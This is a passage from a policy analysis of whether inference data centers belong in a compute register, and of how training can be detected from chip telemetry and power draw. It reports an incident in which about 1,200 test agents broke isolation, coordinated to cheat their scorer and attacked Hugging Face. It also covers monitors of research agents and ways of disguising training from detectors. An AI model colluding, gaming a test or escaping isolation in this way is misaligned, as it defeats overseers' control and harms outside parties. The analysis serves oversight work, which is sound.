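An authority could have reasons to register an inference site even if its owner promises never to train a model there or installs only chips that cannot practically do so. A finished model can do harder tasks when it has more computation for each one, and an operator with more computation in total can run more copies of the model at once. AI developers also do a growing part of their research by running models, so inference helps produce the next model even at a site that does no training. There is some evidence for each of these points, but much of it concerns amounts of computation far below the threshold for a capacity register.

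### More computation for each task

Recent models do better on hard problems when they write out long chains of reasoning, revisit their mistakes or make several attempts. A developer or user can therefore improve results by using more computation to run a model instead of training a larger one, which researchers call inference scaling.

Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, works out what this means for rules that begin at a set amount of training compute, such as the 10^25 FLOP in the EU's AI Act. Ord, a researcher at Oxford, uses a rule of thumb that ten times as much inference on a task improves a model about as much as five times as much pre-training. Suppose a developer spends 10^24 FLOP on training a model, a tenth of the EU figure, and then gives it 10,000 times the usual inference on a task:

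10^24 × 5^4 ≈ 6 × 10^26 FLOP

On that task the model should perform like one that took 6 × 10^26 FLOP to train, which is above both the EU's threshold and the 10^26 in the Commerce proposal. The studies behind the rule allow a factor of about three to ten in place of five, so the figure could lie between 10^26 and 10^28. Ord adds that many techniques reach a plateau beyond which more computation doesn't help, although developers keep finding ways to move it. OpenAI's o3 model could use 10,000 times as much computation as the company's smallest reasoning model.

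The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, has since measured how token budgets affect models' performance on hacking exercises. Its paper *More compute, more capability* reports that with 2.5 million tokens per attempt, the best models had an 80% chance of completing a task that takes a skilled person about two hours. With 50 million tokens, 20 times as many, they had the same chance on a task of about 14 hours, roughly seven times as long. AISI's earlier study with the security company Irregular, *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points, so each further gain takes more tokens than the last. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

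Hacking may benefit more than most tasks from extra computation, which seems to help most when an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. AISI found gains of about 25% on software engineering tasks when the budget rose from 1 million to 10 million tokens, but on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget.

These budgets require few chips. At AISI's limit of 50 million tokens, an attempt cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. If all $60 went on chips at $1.50 per chip-hour, the lower of the two prices that Denain and Wu assume, it would pay for 40 chip-hours. AISI also mentions a model that used up to a billion tokens to make progress on rebuilding existing software, work that would have taken an engineer weeks. At the same price per token, a billion tokens would take 800 chip-hours, which a site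 with 101,000 H100s supplies in about half a minute.

Someone who wants a more capable hacking agent could therefore get the extra computation from a few hundred chips, at a site too small for a register with a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s to list. Inference scaling requires a very large site only when an operator gives a great many tasks such budgets at once. Even then, as Ord points out, the operator has to choose between running more tasks and giving each task more inference. If each task takes 100 times as much inference, the same chips can handle one-hundredth as many tasks.

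Ord's argument weakens the case for thresholds on training runs more than the case for registering sites by capacity. In his terms, a training threshold is meant to regulate dangerous objects rather than dangerous uses of them, and it fails once a small model can perform like a large one. Installed capacity covers both training and inference, so a register of all large sites avoids this problem, but exempting inference sites would bring it back. But Ord also expects inference to be easier than training to spread over several locations, so a company that relied on inference scaling could keep each of its sites below the registration threshold.

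### Whether the line between training and inference still matters

Inference can also feed back into training. Ord's example is AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's program for playing the board game Go. Its model looked at a position and suggested moves. A search program ran the model thousands of times to look further ahead, and so played better than the model alone. DeepMind then trained the model to predict the moves that the search had chosen, and repeated the cycle with the improved model. Each round used 25,000 games, and the program played 4.9 million games in 40 days.

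At the end of training, the program was rated 5,185 with the search and 3,055 without it. The best human players were then rated in the low 3,000s. Under the rating formula, the model alone would be expected to win about one game in 200,000 against the same model with the search. Both versions used the same weights, so the whole difference came from inference. Generating the self-play games was also inference, although DeepMind used the games only as training data.

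Ord thinks developers might improve language models in the same way, by training a model to give directly the answers it could previously reach only through long reasoning. He is unsure whether this would work or soon plateau. If it worked, a company could make its best model much more capable without anyone outside knowing, because he reads the AI Act as requiring oversight only when the company deploys the model. He therefore favors rules that make companies disclose their current capabilities and their immediate plans to increase them.

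Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, agree that training and inference have become harder to separate. They write that pre-training compute predicts a model's abilities less well than it used to, because developers now also rely on reasoning when the model answers, on synthetic data and on self-play like AlphaGo Zero's. They would count inference towards the training threshold when a developer builds it into the training process. They would exclude the extra inference that others use after release, since the threshold applies to the model's developer. That limit is reasonable for a rule about developers, but less so for a register of data centers, where the duty falls on the operator.

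*Beyond Training* (2026) calls current compute governance "a governance of training". In its account of the recent literature, training thresholds are still useful for a first screening, but governments also need separate rules for inference. The paper rates possible methods of monitoring, verifying and enforcing such rules by how ready the technology is. A register would not monitor, verify or enforce anything by itself, but officials would need something like one to know where to apply these methods.

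Yet training still accounts for much of the difference between models. AISI tested seven models, released over eighteen months, on a simulated 32-step attack against a corporate network. With 10 million tokens each, OpenAI's GPT-4o of August 2024 completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 of February 2026 completed 9.8, almost six times as many. Giving a model 100 million tokens instead improved its result by at most 59%.

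In later tests with up to 100 million tokens, AISI found that Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the attack, in three of ten attempts, and AISI reports that a later version finished it in six of ten. Newer models also gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so the value of extra inference depends partly on the training that came before it. The line between training and inference therefore remains a fair guide to where new abilities come from, but a poor guide to where people use them or where developers do the work that leads to the next model.

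### How many agents one site could run

A large inference site may matter most for the number of agents it can run at once. No developer publishes this number for a site, but one can estimate it for 150,000 H100s. The estimate here assumes that an agent writes 50 tokens a second while it works, which is probably high because agents often wait for other programs to respond.

The site would generate enough tokens for 8.4 million agents if each chip matched the rate in the LMSYS test of a DeepSeek model, about 2,800 tokens per second. That estimate is almost certainly too high for a site running frontier agents, because other servers in the test processed the input and DeepSeek's model uses only a small part of its weights for each token.

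For a more cautious estimate, take a model with a trillion weights, which Ord gives as a rough figure for models at the level of GPT-4. Suppose that the model uses every weight for each token, at two operations per weight, and that the chips reach 10% of their peak speed:

150,000 × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.1 ÷ (2 × 10^12 FLOP per token) = 7.5 million tokens per second

At 50 tokens per second each, the site could run 150,000 agents, or one per chip. That number would fall further, to 25,000, if the agents read five new tokens for every one they wrote and reading took as much computation per token as writing.

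| Assumptions | Agents at 150,000 H100s | H100s needed for 30,000 agents | H100s needed for 1,200 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMSYS' rate, writing only | 8.4 million | about 540 | about 22 |
| Trillion-weight model at 10% of peak, writing only | 150,000 | 30,000 | 1,200 |
| The same, with five tokens read for each one written | 25,000 | 180,000 | 7,200 |

The price of AISI's hacking attempts provides a rough check. An average attempt at $10 would pay for about seven chip-hours at $1.50 each, so 150,000 chips could complete at least 22,500 attempts an hour, unless the developers sold their tokens below cost. If each attempt lasted five hours, which is a guess, the site would have more than 110,000 agents working at once. That is closest to the middle row and suggests that a site of this size could run roughly 100,000 frontier agents. Running around the clock, they would work as many hours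 a week as 420,000 full-time employees, although many of their tasks would fail or need a person's help.

Inference capacity also limits what a thief could do with a stolen model. Ord notes that if good results need a lot of inference, someone who steals the weights still has to pay for it, and running the model as widely as companies now run leading models would cost much more than training it did. The same applies to models whose weights are public. A list of large inference sites would therefore show who could run a powerful model on a very large scale, whatever its source.

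### The agents in the July 2026 incident

Evidence that a large number of agents can itself be a risk comes mainly from one incident. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased internal model, on tasks that involved breaking into software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. METR, which studies what AI agents can do, sent two of its staff and a Redwood Research researcher to OpenAI to examine what happened.

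According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The attack grew out of joint attempts to cheat the program that scored the test and seems to have been mainly a way to learn how that program worked.

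The number of agents mattered because they divided up the work. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others passed on parts of theirs. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments that gave the rest useful information. METR concludes that the group reached results no agent could have reached alone.

The investigators spent only six days on site and had to leave much of the analysis of more than a thousand long transcripts to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR took no payment, though it used OpenAI's models for free in its experiments. The exact counts may be off, but the messages are good evidence that the agents under investigation coordinated.

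The July experiments were evaluations, so a site that did nothing else would be 100% inference, measured by operation. The incident supports the view that inference can be dangerous at a site that never trains. It gives less support to a threshold of 10^20 FLOP/s, because 1,200 agents would have needed between about 20 and 7,200 H100s on the estimates above, far fewer than the 101,000 at which registration would begin. The danger depended on which models OpenAI was running, what they could access and how closely they were monitored.

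A larger site could still make such an incident worse or more likely. When an operator launches more agents, one of them is more likely to find a gap in the controls, and more agents can then use it. In July, more than 50 agents joined the main message board within a few hours of the first message. But a single incident isn't enough to tell how the risk grows with the number of agents.

### Research by running models

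Developers also run many agents for their own research. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's figure of about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026 on its most-used internal platform. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* gives a figure of over 30,000 for the whole company. If the figure covers only one platform, the company's total may be higher. On the middle estimate, 30,000 agents need about 30,000 H100s, so Anthropic could run all of them at a site well below the running figure.

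Anthropic also reported that a monitoring program checked every action before the agent carried it out. In August, the program analyzed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000. According to Mint, a second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and passed about 50 to people. Because so few cases reach a person, the safety of the whole group depends heavily on how well the automated checks work, and outsiders have only the company's account of that.

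OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents worked fewer total hours than its research staff before June, but by mid-August they worked 3.1 eight-hour days for each day of human work. The median researcher used more than $600 of inference a day at the prices outside customers pay.

Hours and spending are only loosely related to progress, and OpenAI doesn't expect its research as a whole to speed up as much as these figures. People had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Anthropic estimates from its internal records that Claude "leads" 26% of the company's research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means that Claude mostly completes a task by itself from a general instruction while a person supervises.

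Research agents running on inference compute can write code, find faults and monitor training runs, but someone still has to train models to find out whether an idea works. OpenAI says compute is one of the limits on progress and expects that it may matter more as other limits ease. A site that ran only research agents would therefore need training machines elsewhere before its work could lead to a better model. If the register included those machines, officials would already know about a large part of the operation.

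Research agents could become much more important. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes a scenario from Anthropic in which AI does most of the development work while people still choose its direction, so that a company of 100 people could do the work of 100,000. Nobody knows whether this will happen, but if it does, a company's inference capacity would be a measure of how much research it can do.

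Outsiders have few ways to check how much AI research is automated. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, found that evidence on the subject came almost entirely from patchy, voluntary releases by companies. The figures from Anthropic and OpenAI are of this kind, though more detailed than earlier releases. A register could require companies to disclose some of this information, but only if its form included questions about research agents.

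### Inference that poses little danger

Much of what large sites do has little to do with hacking or automated research. Their chips are used to recommend posts and videos, answer search queries, make images and help people with office work. Even among agents, most activity seems to be routine. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports a study by Anthropic in which software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' actions through the company's public service, while other industries had barely begun to use agents.

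These facts count against treating every inference site as dangerous, but they are less useful for deciding which sites a register should exempt. "Software engineering" could mean work on a shop's website or on the code for training a new model. A site's work can also change when customers send different requests, with no change to its hardware. Exempting sites that only rank posts or make images would be easier to defend than exempting inference in general, although officials would have to rely on the operator's description of what the models do.

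A stronger objection is that a register of buildings does not show which model runs in each one or what people use it for, and the risk depends on both. A site with 150,000 H100s serving a small, weak model may pose less danger than one with 5,000 running the most capable model. An authority worried about AI agents might learn more from the few companies that develop frontier models than from the many that own large buildings.

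That objection is correct, but it applies to training sites too. A basic entry for a training site gives the owner, location and number of chips, but not the model being trained. If this makes the entry for an inference site worthless, it makes the whole register worthless. Erben and colleagues suggest a more modest use for such a list, in which regulators map large clusters, with their sizes and owners, to learn which companies could be hosting undeclared training runs. To find out who is behind the work on rented machines, they propose separate identity checks on cloud companies' large customers.

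### What register entries would have shown

Suppose each of the cases above took place at a site big enough to register, and the operator had filed the site's owner, address, installed capacity and declared use.

| Case | What the entry would have shown | What it would have left out |
|---|---|---|
| AISI's hacking tests | That the company serving the model had a large site | The token budget, the task and the customer |
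| Anthropic's agents in August | The owner and size of the site, and Anthropic's name if the form asked for tenants | The number of agents, their share of the research and how Anthropic monitored them |
| OpenAI's restrictions on its Astra model in August | No change | A sharp fall in the chips running Astra and a rise in those running other models |
| The July incident | Whom to contact, and where the machines were | The number of agents, the models and the failure to isolate them |

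The Astra case shows how much the work inside a data center can change while its register entry stays the same. On August 7, after early signs that Astra might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI restricted work on it to more secure environments. Over the following week, the number of chips assigned to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The number assigned to reinforcement learning on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of that drop. These percentages imply that Astra-class models had been using about a quarter of the reinforcement learning chips, and that the total fell by only about 2%. To know whether the restrictions were working, an official would have needed figures on individual models, probably every week.

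A register with quarterly filings would have been too slow to warn anyone about the July incident. The agents' activity lasted from July 8 to about July 13. On July 20, OpenAI temporarily shut down the service that ran its training environments, after it discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. But if a victim had reported the attack before anyone knew its source, officials could have started their inquiries with a list of large AI sites and their operators.

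Operators could also report on the form which developers' models run at a site and whether a developer uses the site for its own research agents. The number of agents changes by the hour, but these answers probably change over months, so the short annual filing could include them. They would distinguish a site that ranks videos from one that runs tens of thousands of research agents. If a rule exempted sites that mostly run inference, neither site's operator would have to report this.

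## Checking an operator's claim that a site runs inference

Officials need a way to check what a site runs, because otherwise any operator could get the exemption by asking for it. They could rely on the operator's own statement, records from the company that rents out the chips, readings from the chips themselves, or meters that the operator doesn't control. Each successive option requires less trust in the operator but more equipment and more access to the building.

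Signals from a chip can show whether a workload meets a definition of inference based on the operations the chip performs, but not one based on the purpose of the work. Only documents or people can show whether a machine was producing training rollouts or answers for customers.

### The operator's statement

In the simplest check, the operator would declare the site's use on its registration form, and the authority would accept the answer. Officials would have a signed statement, but they would have to trust the operator completely.

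Most operators would probably tell the truth, since a lie would save them only a short filing and could bring a penalty. But a register of frontier training exists partly to find runs that companies would rather not report, and those companies have the strongest motive to sign a false statement.

An operator's statement is more useful if it is specific enough for later evidence to contradict. "The site mostly runs inference" is hard to disprove, but job records or a former employee could disprove "No job that changed a model's weights used more than 5,000 chips this quarter."

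### Records from the cloud provider

When one company owns the chips and another uses them, the owner has records of its own. Heim and colleagues would make these providers the record keepers for AI regulation, much as banks have to check and document their customers. In interviews with six commercial providers and a reading of published privacy policies, Heim and colleagues found that providers already keep most of what a basic check would need:

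| Record | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address, payment details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Hardware rented and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw and traffic between machines | Yes, for maintenance | Only by changing the work itself, probably at a cost in speed |
| Activity of individual chips | Some do | Only by changing the work itself, probably at a cost in speed |
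| Code and data | No | Does not apply |

Billing records can sometimes settle the question by arithmetic. A customer that rents 10,000 H100s for 90 days has at most

10,000 × 9.9 × 10^14 FLOP/s × 7.8 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 7.7 × 10^25 FLOP

and so can't have completed a run of 10^26 operations on those machines, whatever it did with them. At a third of peak speed it would still have about 2.6 × 10^25, so the same records could not rule out a run above the EU's line of 10^25. For a tenant with a whole site of 101,000 H100s, they rule out neither.

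For such a tenant, the provider has to look at how the chips behave. Using this behavior to tell whether chips are training, running inference or doing other work is called workload classification. Heim and colleagues expect a frontier training run to keep tens of thousands of chips steadily busy, with regular traffic among them and little traffic to the outside internet. A chat site would usually show a different pattern.

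Heim and colleagues propose that a provider identify which of its clusters could train a frontier model. It would then verify the identity of every customer on those clusters, ask what each one intends to do, test the answer with an automatic classifier, and investigate where the classifier was unsure. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for large jobs. Their best evidence was that classifiers could distinguish ten types of AI model with 95% accuracy, on jobs that researchers had mostly run themselves. They warned that even a 5% error rate might be too high if an error meant reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

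This approach requires trusting the provider instead of the user, and the user pays the provider. It also depends on the two being separate companies. When a developer trains on its own chips in its own building, the provider's records come from the same company that made the claim. Heim and colleagues want the rules to cover computing that a company supplies to itself, so that nobody can avoid them by calling its use internal. That closes a legal gap, but it does not provide an independent check on the operator's claim.

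### Why training leaves a mark

In a large training run, the chips alternate between computing and exchanging results, and they draw less power during the exchange. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) models this as a cycle lasting between about two-thirds of a second and two seconds, with computing taking up 55 to 80% of the cycle and power falling by roughly 30% during the exchange. Because the chips are synchronized, the whole building's power draw rises and falls about once a second.

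Inference mostly lacks this common cycle, because each group of chips works on a set of requests that changes at every step as some finish and others begin. Its power draw therefore fluctuates irregularly, and the fluctuations of separate groups partly cancel out.

Training also affects the power use of a single chip. To train on a piece of text, the chip first runs the model forward, as it does in inference, and then runs backward through it to work out how each weight should change. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass, so training on a text uses about three times as much energy as the forward pass alone. The chip's power then dips briefly while it updates the weights, because memory speed limits that step.

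*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that classification works only while training and inference have distinct signatures, and that the two may become harder to separate as they converge. This is already partly true of reinforcement learning, whose rollouts run in independent groups, so a meter would probably pick up only the update steps.

### The chips' own readings

Nvidia's chips report their power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and how busy they are. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested whether nine of these standard readings, taken once a second, are enough to identify training. The readings contain no model weights, data or code, so an operator would not have to reveal trade secrets.

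Rahman and Tajdari carried out 1,404 runs of 162 workloads on nine chip models, from a laptop GPU to Nvidia's B200 data center chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 did other work, such as scientific computing or video processing, or left the chip idle. They trained a random forest, a program that takes a vote among hundreds of decision trees, on most of the runs and tested it on runs left out of its training.

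The classifier was right 98.2% of the time. It detected 98.9% of the training and mislabeled 3.06% of everything else as training. Rahman and Tajdari also tested it on each chip model after leaving that model out of its training data, and it was at least 99% accurate on ordinary workloads. An authority could therefore probably use one classifier at sites with different Nvidia chips, though the experiment did not include Google's or Amazon's. Detection falls when an operator disguises its training, and it fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest cases in this study.

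All these figures assume the readings are genuine. Monfared, Ganji and colleagues (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, point out that current GPUs offer few readings an outsider can trust, and that a well-resourced holder can modify the chips. These weaknesses may not matter much if a cloud provider takes the readings from machines it controls, because the customer controls only its own software. But an operator that owns its machines could alter the readings at any point before they reach the official.

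Rahman and Tajdari say that checking would in that case require a protected route for reading the chip, a signature that proves where the data came from, and monitoring software that the operator can't replace. No chip has all of these protections yet. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, describe how future chips could securely report how much computation they have done and which other chips they work with. They leave open how to stop physical tampering by attackers as capable as governments, how to protect companies' secrets, and how much the changes would cost. A register that started soon would mostly list sites whose chips lack the protections.

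### Meters outside the operator's control

An inspector who doesn't trust the chip's readings can measure the electricity going into it. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second traces while the chip trained or ran one of 17 openly published models, or did one of 25 other tasks. Their classifier sorted the traces into training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy on models that weren't in its training data. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but the result changed little when they kept only one in 256, so cheaper equipment might be enough.

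The operator does not have to supply any data, but it does have to let inspectors reach the chips, and Gargiulo and Kulp expect that the authority would probably have to monitor the site continuously. Inspectors would not need a probe on every chip. Suppose that 30,000 of a site's 150,000 chips are training, and inspectors pick 30 chips at random. The chance that at least one of the 30 is training is

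1 − 0.8^30 ≈ 99.9%

But if each probe also had a 3% chance of a false alarm, an honest site would have a 60% chance of at least one alarm among its 30 chips. Inspectors would do better to count the alarms, expecting six or seven at the site that trains and about one at the honest site.

A meter on the building's power supply needs no access to the chips. Kimpson and colleagues simulated power data for a site where one main job takes 90% of the AI power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. They compared 200 five-minute recordings in which the main job was training with 200 in which it was inference. Their detector looks for a cycle in power use that repeats about once a second and tracks it as it speeds up or slows down, a technique from sonar and gravitational-wave astronomy. The cycle drifts this way in real training runs, for example when one overheating chip delays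 all the others.

When the operator did not try to hide the training, the detector caught at least 96% of the training runs with a false-alarm rate of 1%. A simpler test for a fixed frequency caught 98% when the cycle was steady, but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. This is a modest requirement, but a billing meter that totals electricity over several minutes would miss the cycle.

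Officials who use such a meter need to trust only that nobody has tampered with it. But it detects only a regular cycle, and some inference has one too, such as large batches or servers that only process incoming prompts. Kimpson and colleagues suggest that inspectors keep a list of each site's known cycles, as gravitational-wave researchers do for their instruments.

The meter also can't show how large a training run is. This is a serious weakness for a rule about sites that *mostly* run inference, because such sites may do some training. An exempt operator allowed to fine-tune models on a fifth of its chips may produce the same kind of signal as one that trains on all of them. Measuring total electricity use doesn't solve this. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, find that total energy alone sets only a weak limit on undeclared computing, although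 the limit becomes much tighter if inspectors can re-run the declared work.

### Comparing a chip with its declared work

The classifiers described so far learn to recognize training. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead built a monitor that learns to recognize only the work the operator declares. Inspectors record the chip's supply current while it does that work, and a later alarm means the chip is doing something else.

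Kimpson recorded the electric current drawn by one H200 chip for 23.4 hours while it ran a small language model, trained it, did other computing or sat idle. A monitor learned from recordings of three declared activities: reading prompts, generating text and waiting. In a separate day of recordings, it caught all 188 episodes of training placed among declared inference, some as short as five seconds, with a median delay of three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for nearly all of that time and generated text for less than half an hour, so the false-alarm rate on a busy chip could still be as high as about six an hour.

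An alarm from this monitor means that the chip's activity was undeclared, which may not mean training. For example, the monitor was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared scientific-style computing. It also depends entirely on the recordings. When Kimpson left out the recordings of an idle chip, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. With recordings from a single session, it flagged 29% of the same work on other days. Faulty recordings can also make the monitor miss undeclared work without causing any alarms that would reveal the fault. Inspectors therefore have to witness the recording, repeat it over several days, and then run some known training to confirm that the monitor reacts.

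This method would suit a site that runs a few models in the same way for months. A developer that releases a new model every few weeks, or a cloud company with hundreds of customers, would have to keep inviting inspectors back to make new recordings. Kimpson did not test how the recording work grows with the number of declared uses.

### Alarms at 200 declared sites

Accuracy of 98% sounds high enough for enforcement, but the number of false alarms also depends on how many sites are honest. Suppose that operators have declared 200 sites as inference, and 4 of them are in fact training. If Rahman and Tajdari's rates applied to whole sites, the authority would expect:

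4 × 0.989 ≈ 4 true alarms

196 × 0.0306 ≈ 6 false alarms

The check would catch all four training sites among the 200, but six of its ten alarms would be for honest operators. The share of false alarms rises as more operators are honest. With only one training site, the check would raise about six false alarms and one true one, compared with about five false and 40 true if there were 40 training sites.

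The table applies other published rates to the same 200 sites.

| Rates | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari, all runs: 98.9% caught, 3.06% false | 4.0 | 6.0 | 40% |
| Rahman and Tajdari, lowest rate on the hardest cases: 43% caught, 3.06% false | 1.7 | 6.0 | 22% |
| Kimpson and colleagues, five minutes: 96% caught, 1% false | 3.8 | 2.0 | 66% |
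| Kimpson and colleagues, hardest runs over a day: 87% caught, 0.1% false | 3.5 | 0.2 | 95% |

None of these is a measured rate for sites. Rahman and Tajdari's figures describe 30-second windows of runs on one to eight chips, and Kimpson and colleagues' come from simulations. The table shows how quickly false alarms add up, but an authority could not use it to predict how many to expect.

### Watching for a day instead of five minutes

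An authority would watch a site for much longer than five minutes, which can make its conclusions better or much worse, depending on how it combines the results from each five-minute window. A day contains 288 of these windows. If a single alarm were enough to accuse a site, and each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, about 94% of honest sites would be accused within a day (1 − 0.99^288).

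The better method is to accumulate evidence over many windows. An honest site should have about three windows flagged by mistake each day. A training run that the detector misses in 73% of windows would still produce about 78 flags a day, far too many to be chance. Kimpson and colleagues used a running score that rises with each suspicious window and raises an alarm about the site only when the total is high enough. In 2,000 simulated days without a main training run, it raised three alarms, close to their target rate of 0.1%.

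On the 200 simulated runs that were hardest to detect, the score flagged 44% within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% after a day. Nearly all of the remaining 13% would have escaped detection however long the meter ran, because their windows looked almost the same as an honest site's. But in a small experiment on a real chip, training disguised in this way needed about 93% more compute to reach the same result. A frontier run lasts weeks or months, so an authority can wait a day for a more reliable answer.

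### From one chip to a whole site

Nobody has published a test of these methods at a working data center. Gargiulo and Kulp measured one chip, as did Kimpson, and Rahman and Tajdari used at most eight chips together. Kimpson and colleagues based their model of training on published measurements, but they built their model of inference themselves and have not compared it with real recordings. The false-alarm rate depends on the inference model, because that model represents the honest sites.

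A large site would make some things easier. The cycle should stand out more when thousands of chips keep in step, and Rahman and Tajdari caught at least 99.6% of training that used several chips, including training that was disguised. Officials could also use a chip classifier to estimate a site's training share, which is the figure that a "mostly inference" rule needs. If a fifth of chip-time went to training, Rahman and Tajdari's rates would flag

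0.2 × 98.9% + 0.8 × 3.06% ≈ 22%

of all windows, compared with 3% at a site that never trained. An official who knew both error rates could work back from 22% to the true share of 20%.

That calculation works only if the classifier makes the same mistakes at the site as it did in the laboratory. Thousands of chips at one site run the same software, so an unusual but innocent service could trigger false alarms on all of them at once, and collecting more data would not correct the error. Kimpson found an example in his recordings of a single chip processing prompts. One published version of Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier labelled 2.4% of the windows as training, and another labelled all of them.

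Larger sites would also produce more false alarms. If each chip's monitor raised one every 8.8 hours, a site with 101,000 chips would produce about 11,500 an hour. An authority could not investigate each one, so it would need rules for combining them, which it would have to develop at real sites with cooperative operators.

The acceptable rate of false alarms depends on what an alarm leads to. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which starts an inquiry but doesn't prove a violation. If the authority responds by asking for job records, six false alarms among 200 sites add a few days of work. If an operator automatically loses its exemption or pays a fine, the same error rate would be hard to defend.

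Officials need the site's address, its operator's name and some idea of its size to carry out any of these checks. An operator that accepts such checks, or an audit, as a condition of exemption has therefore already given them most of the information a short registration form would ask for.

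## Choosing a rule and testing it on sample sites

Drafters could require inference sites to register like any other site. They could instead exempt a site based on its operator's statement, its chips or an audit, set a higher threshold for inference sites, or let them file a shorter form. Applying all six rules to the same few sites is the easiest way to see how they differ.

### Five sample sites

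The sites in the table are invented. All exceed the trigger of 10^20 FLOP/s, or about 101,000 H100s. A chip-hour here means one hour of one H100-equivalent.

| Site | Size in H100-equivalents | What the chips do | Training in 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 300,000 | Train frontier models around the clock | 216 million chip-hours |
| B | 150,000, general-purpose chips | Serve customers for 16 hours a day and train for 8 hours at night | 36 million chip-hours |
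| C | 120,000, chips that cannot practically train | Serve customers | None |
| D | 150,000, general-purpose chips | Recommend posts and videos, while a tenth of the chips retrain the ranking models for two days a week | 3 million chip-hours |
| E | 200,000, general-purpose chips | Run a frontier developer's research agents, whose experiments take place at another site | None |

B spends a third of its chip-hours on training and D about 3%. A rule also needs a limit on the amount of training, and 10 million chip-hours in 30 days would be convenient. If the chips reach 30% of their peak speed, that much training comes to:

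10^7 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.3 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

This is just above the EU AI Act's threshold of 10^25. B is more than three times the figure, and D is less than a third of it.

### Registering every site

> The operator of a data center with an installed computing capacity of at least 10^20 FLOP/s, counted in 16-bit arithmetic without sparsity, must register it within 30 days of reaching that capacity, whatever work the site does.

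Under this clause, nobody has to define inference or prove anything about it. The operator counts its chips, and an official who doubts the number can compare it with delivery records. The entry also stays correct when the operator changes what it uses the chips for.

A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*, came close to this rule before it lapsed. It would have made "covered data centers" report to a new office in the Commerce Department. It defined these as machines in one place with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, "including those connected by data center networking" at over 100 gigabits per second for training frontier models. "Including" usually introduces an example rather than a condition, so the definition arguably also covered a site that runs a chatbot. But the owner of such a site could have argued that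 the words about training limited the whole definition.

The rule's weakness is that very different sites get the same form. If the form is long, the owner of an inference site has to answer questions about training runs that never take place, and officials have to read the answers. This burden is small for buildings of this size, unless the legislature later requires every registered site to undergo audits or meet security standards.

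### Exempting sites on their declared use

> An operator does not have to register a site if more than half of the site's AI compute goes to inference in every 30-day period. The operator must sign a declaration to that effect each year and keep it for five years.

This exemption is the cheapest to run because it needs no inspectors or meters. It would also spare officials many entries from sites that have no connection to frontier training.

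But the authority never receives the declaration, so it has no statement to compare with later evidence. An operator that wants to hide a training run can sign a false declaration and keep it on file. B qualifies even with a truthful declaration, because two-thirds of its compute goes to customers. If the rule made operators send the declaration to the authority, officials would at least have a name and an address, but the operator would then have effectively registered.

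Rules about inference often have this problem. *Beyond Training* rates 20 methods of governing inference and finds that 15 rely on technology companies already use commercially, but those 15 are ready to use only if the company cooperates. It rates none of the 20 as adequate against a state that runs the models itself and is determined to cheat. A declaration that stays in the operator's own files depends on cooperation more than most of these methods do.

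### Exempting chips that cannot train

> An operator may leave out of its installed capacity any chip whose manufacturer has certified in writing that the chip cannot practically be used to train AI models.

Here the exemption depends on the hardware, which an official can check from a certificate and an invoice, and it stays in place when the site's customers change. The Californian phrase "can be used for training" would have had a similar effect, and a bill in the Massachusetts Legislature repeats that definition almost word for word.

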